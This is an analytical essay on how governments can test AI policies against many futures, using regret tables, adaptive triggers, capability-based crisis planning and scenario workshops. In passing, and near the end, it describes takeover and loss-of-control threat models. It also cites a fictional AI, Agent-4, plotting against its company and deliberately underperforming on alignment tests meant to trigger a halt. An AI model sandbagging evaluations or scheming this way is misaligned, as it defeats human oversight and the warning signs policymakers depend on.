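In robust decision making, analysts start with the policies and look for conditions that would make each one fail. Analysts often use a different method, in which they ask people to agree on how likely each future is and then recommend the policy with the highest expected value. That method works badly for AI because anyone who disputes the probabilities will also dispute the recommendation.

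An early RAND study of climate policy shows the steps. The researchers listed four policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. They decided how to measure success and listed what they didn't know, such as how cheap clean technology would become and how quickly businesses would hear about it.

Next they generated 1,611 futures. Their computer model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they searched for combinations that were as different from each other as possible but still fitted economic theory and 50 years of data. In each future they calculated every policy's *regret*, which is how much worse it did than the best policy available in that future.

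The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. Suppose a tax does badly in 300 of the futures, and in nearly all of those, businesses are slow to learn about new technology. This pattern is more useful than a failure rate because the analysts can add a remedy to the policy and test it again. In the RAND study, the combination of taxes and subsidies proved robust.

The method needs a model, but the model doesn't have to predict well. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues in combat simulation to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, saying that their models gave insight, not predictions. Such a model can still show which plans depend on which assumptions. But it can't reveal a failure that its builders never thought to include, which is a serious limitation when testing AI policies.

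The futures also have to describe things the government doesn't control. The two endings of *AI 2027* don't qualify as they stand, because they follow from the committee's vote. To test policies with the story, someone would have to identify what the committee could not decide, such as whether Agent-4 is plotting against the company and whether China would keep racing.

### An invented regret table

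Suppose a government can halt advanced AI, run a fast national project, or choose staged oversight, in which development continues in steps while the government prepares the means to halt it. Four futures are possible. In the first, any superintelligence built in a hurry will take over. In the second, its builders can control it. In the third, AI progress plateaus whatever the government does. In the fourth, rival developers stay about level and their systems cause repeated accidents.

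All the scores below are invented, and higher is better. Regret is in brackets.

| | Halt | Fast national project | Staged oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 8 (0) | 0 (8) | 5 (3) |
| Controlled superintelligence | 5 (4) | 9 (0) | 4 (5) |
| Plateau | 2 (6) | 4 (4) | 8 (0) |
| Rival systems, repeated accidents | 3 (4) | 2 (5) | 7 (0) |
| Highest regret in the first two futures | 4 | 8 | 5 |
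| Highest regret in all four | 6 | 8 | 5 |

One common rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A government that considered only takeover and controlled superintelligence would halt, because that would limit its regret to 4 points. If it considered all four futures, it would choose staged oversight, because halting does badly in a plateau, where it gives up useful technology even though no disaster would have occurred.

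Whoever chooses the futures can therefore influence which policy comes first. If the only futures are controlled superintelligence and a plateau, the fast project comes first because its highest regret is 4, compared with 5 for staged oversight and 6 for halting. With the same scores, each of the three policies comes first under some selection of futures. Someone who had just read a story with two endings might list only the first two futures and sincerely believe the list was complete.

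The rule's choice also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose an official adds a reckless crash programme that scores 11 if superintelligence is controllable and 0 in every other future. Its highest regret is 8, so the rule would never select it. But adding it raises the best available score in the controllable future from 9 to 11, which raises the highest regret of staged oversight to 7. The rule now selects halting, whose highest regret is 6.

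A policy's average score depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. Staged oversight has the best average across the four futures, 6 against 4.5 for halting. But if the analyst splits takeover into four versions with identical scores, halting has the better average, 6 against about 5.6. Splitting a future this way doesn't change a policy's highest regret, but one extreme future can determine it. A careful analyst would try several rules and report when they disagree.

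People can also influence a list of futures by choosing what information its writers see. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Showing participants real but one-sided views of the business environment could dramatically change the scenarios they developed. A government could reduce this problem by letting opponents of each policy add the future in which they expect it to fail.

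### Warning signs agreed in advance

Staged oversight does well in the table partly because it can change as evidence arrives. Flood planners have worked out how to write down such a policy. The approach began in the Netherlands after new climate scenarios forced officials to revise their plans, according to *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024). Planners wanted a method that relied less on any particular scenario, so they asked under what conditions, such as a certain sea level, the present defences would no longer be good enough. A new scenario then changes when the next measure is due, but the sequence of measures can stay the same.

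In Auckland Council's flooding example, the council has to take additional or different action once floods become more frequent than an agreed level. The trigger comes before serious damage occurs, because the response takes time. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year and a new barrier takes 20 years to build, the trigger has to be at least 20 centimetres below the level at which the old barrier fails. The UK government's *Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management* calls the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan a world-leading example of such a plan in use.

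AI leaves much less time. GO-Science's figures imply that the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time doubled roughly every three months between early 2024 and early 2026. If that trend continues and a safety measure takes a year to put in place, task length will grow 16-fold in the meantime. So if the danger started when AI could do 32-week tasks, a government would have to begin putting the measure in place by the time AI could do two-week tasks.

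*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), proposes similar warning signs. It suggests governments reconsider their plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The review also matches the evidence to the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests before companies release it, while help for workers can respond to actual job losses. But governments would have to set up unemployment insurance and retraining programmes years before those losses.

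The review separates policies that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as hiring people who can evaluate it, from those that make sense only if it arrives at a particular time. Strict near-term safety rules, for example, make sense only if advanced AI is coming soon. Language models wrote most of the review's text, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. The review offers a way to organise decisions but does not test whether governments that use it decide better.

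Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and no single milestone dramatically changed policy. They conclude that people can't specify the right thresholds in advance and will argue about what each one means. But the same history could also support automatic responses, since officials who are free to reinterpret every warning may never act on one. A compromise would be a trigger that automatically pauses a project briefly while officials decide what to do. A false alarm might then do little harm, and whoever wanted to continue would have to argue for it.

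### Preparing for AI crises

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that governments should stop preparing mainly for the most likely crisis. They recommend *capability-based planning*, which defence planners already use. A government imagines many different crises, works out what it would need to be able to do in each, and prioritises the abilities that would help most often or prevent the worst results.

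They collected 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat they chose three yes-or-no questions in advance and looked for scenarios covering every combination of answers. For loss of control, one question was whether AI had already begun to improve itself. They wanted to avoid a mistake that American emergency planners had made in the 2000s, when 12 of the 15 official scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

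The team then listed 65 government capabilities, such as containing a model that is already in use. It had time to rate only 13, and none more than twice. The raters asked whether a capability would be relevant in a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how much it would help and how much harm it might do.

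Mobilising institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules a government might use to set priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed models qualified in 32 per cent. Governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance.

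Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 were ready would be 28 per cent. If the ratings are right, a government that prepared most of the 12 capabilities might still be unable to respond.

Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative, since they made the ratings themselves and covered only a fifth of the list. They acknowledge that leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral, because choosing the scenarios implicitly weights them. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, they kept the most severe one. Most of their scenarios also fit GO-Science's Take-Off world better than its Slow Burn world.

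Their term "no-regret" can also mislead. They apply it to a capability that helps in a scenario without doing much harm, whereas regret in the table above is measured against the best alternative. A capability could help in every crisis even though the money would have done more good elsewhere. Because every scenario is a crisis, the ratings can help a government decide what to prepare but not whether to halt AI development. The ratings also don't specify warning signs, so a government would still need something like the flood planners' triggers.

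Smaller institutions can look for failures in the same way. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, checked the public rules of five Western Australian universities against 15 scenarios, which made 75 cases. The universities had a usable procedure for 16 of the 25 cases in which AI merely assisted a person, and each university covered some of these. They had one for only 4 of the 25 cases in which a person delegated a task to AI, and for none in which AI acted on its own, for example by representing a student in an appeal.

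The documents usually named somebody, but only in general terms, and didn't say how that person should decide. Poudyal coded every case alone and looked only at public documents, so staff might manage better in practice. Still, the exercise found a specific weakness that a university could fix, and didn't require estimating when autonomous AI would arrive.

### Testing a plan with one detailed story

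AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends almost the opposite approach. Anyone who proposes a policy should write a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better, and keep asking what happens next and whether each government and company is acting in line with its incentives. If no such story is possible, something is wrong with the policy.

One of its examples is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect the choice between keeping Agent-4 and shutting it down. The AI Futures Project accepts that the law might still prevent misuse, or help as part of a larger package. But people mainly worried about an arms race and misaligned AI would learn that they need other policies.

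The method also changed the group's own plan. While writing the story that became *AI 2040*, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They could easily have missed this problem in a table of scores. Staged oversight's score of 5 in the takeover future, for example, depends on the assumption that someone can halt the project. Anyone writing that future as a detailed story would have to explain who gives the order, under what law, and why the company obeys.

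One commenter on AI Futures Project's post made a similar point, that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who may decide and who will comply. Another doubted that incentives are a good guide to what governments do, citing President Trump's tariffs. The reply was that a plan may rely on leaders acting against their incentives, but its author should then explain why they would.

A story of success can show that a plan might work, but the same plan can fail in many other futures. AI Futures Project itself warns that writing a scenario in great detail can make the author overestimate its likelihood, and it wants policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. It therefore seems sensible to test a plan briefly in many futures and then write detailed stories about the ones where it does worst.

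### Whether several scenarios improve decisions

Most experiments on scenarios have used students, who made short-term forecasts in the studies described earlier. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied people much more like policymakers. The researchers ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies on what to build over the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners, and the agencies intended to use the results, according to *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016).

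Each expert judged the investments before the workshop, then spent the morning with one scenario and judged them again. In the afternoon the experts saw every scenario, heard how other groups had voted, and discussed which investments would be useful in most futures and wasteful in none. Then they gave their final judgments.

In the first two workshops, between 55 and 70 per cent of judgments changed in some way by the end of the day, but people were no more or less confident overall. At an ocean port, where the researchers measured confidence most finely, the average was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent after. So seeing several futures neither reduced the experts' overconfidence nor left them unable to decide.

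The morning session had a clearer effect. When port experts changed their judgments of investments that were useful in the scenario they had studied, 63 per cent of the changes were more favourable, compared with 47 per cent across all investments. For investments that were wasteful in that scenario, 69 per cent of the changes were less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. People who study only one ending of an AI story might likewise come to prefer policies that do well in it. Experts who had been certain beforehand were about half as likely to change their judgments as the whole group.

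The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether seeing several scenarios makes people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four options, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. The least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent of recommendations, while the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had similar effects. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible options, which may have encouraged people to choose them. The statistical test treated the 351 pairs of recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people. Above all, nobody knows whether the flexible plans were better, because it would take decades to see how well the infrastructure worked.

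In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*) found that scenario planning reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as lives saved instead of lives lost. Scenario planning also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated that quality themselves, and the Bilkent experiment showed that such ratings are weak evidence.

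In the fishery experiment by Gong and colleagues, people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies more often. This result is more encouraging because the researchers could check how each strategy did across the simulated futures. Together, these studies suggest that working through several futures can change which policies people prefer, but they are much weaker evidence that merely reading several scenarios would do so.

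### Urgency, overload and drastic steps

People who fear an imminent takeover could reasonably object that a list of futures weakens the warning. An official who hears that AI might take over, stall, or cause a series of accidents may decide to wait and see. None of the workshops measured whether this happens. But the regret table shows that a government that wants to keep its options open has to start work now, because staged oversight ranks first only if the power to halt is ready when the government needs it. If it isn't ready, and staged oversight's score in the takeover future falls from 5 to 1, its highest regret rises to 7 and halting becomes the better choice.

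Sarma and colleagues present both sides of the argument. Failing to prepare for early superintelligence could be disastrous, but preparing too early can waste money and effort and do harm that is easier to miss. Strict rules can favour large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. If any small chance of catastrophe justified any precaution, precautions would have no limit. Considering a plateau makes people weigh the harms of too much caution, although it also gives opponents of regulation an excuse to consider only those harms.

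Testing a policy against many futures could overload officials if they had to assess every one. Rating all 65 of Mengesha and colleagues' capabilities in all 28 scenarios would take 1,820 judgments from each rater. But analysts can run thousands of cases and report only the two or three conditions in which a policy fails. A single detailed story also takes time to read, and AI Futures Project recommends giving busy policymakers a short list of the main ideas as well. Keeping a plan up to date may be harder than reading it. Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed 238 papers on adaptive planning and found that it was spreading from theory into practice, but that long-term funding and the number of organisations involved remained obstacles.

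The most serious objection is that these methods favour hedging when the situation calls for something drastic. The rule of lowest maximum regret does tend to reward policies that are never terrible, and the transport experts did move towards flexibility. But robust decision making can also show what someone would have to believe for a drastic step to be right. In the invented table, suppose takeover has probability p and the other three futures are equally likely. The expected scores are

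Halt: 8p + (1 − p) × 10/3

Staged oversight: 5p + (1 − p) × 19/3

Halting is better whenever p is above 50 per cent. Lifland's estimate for Plan D, in which American companies race, implies a 75 per cent chance of takeover. Someone who accepted that figure and these scores should prefer to halt, however the remaining 25 per cent was divided. Someone who thought takeover had a 20 per cent chance should prefer staged oversight. The two could then argue about the chance of takeover instead of accusing each other of recklessness or panic.

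Hedging also fails if the warning comes too late. In a takeoff that lasts a few weeks, a government that waits for clear evidence may get it after the AI has become too capable to stop. Flood planners rarely face this problem, because they can measure how fast the sea is rising. A misaligned AI, however, might deliberately do badly on the tests meant to trigger a halt, as Agent-4 does on some alignment tasks in *AI 2027*. The case for halting before warning signs appear is therefore stronger when a government trusts those signs less.

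However, thinking about several futures doesn't always make people cautious. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation experiment in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Imagining different futures helped them switch, mainly by making them believe in the new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had done before. A government that had spent years racing might find it easier to stop if its officials had already worked through a future in which racing failed.
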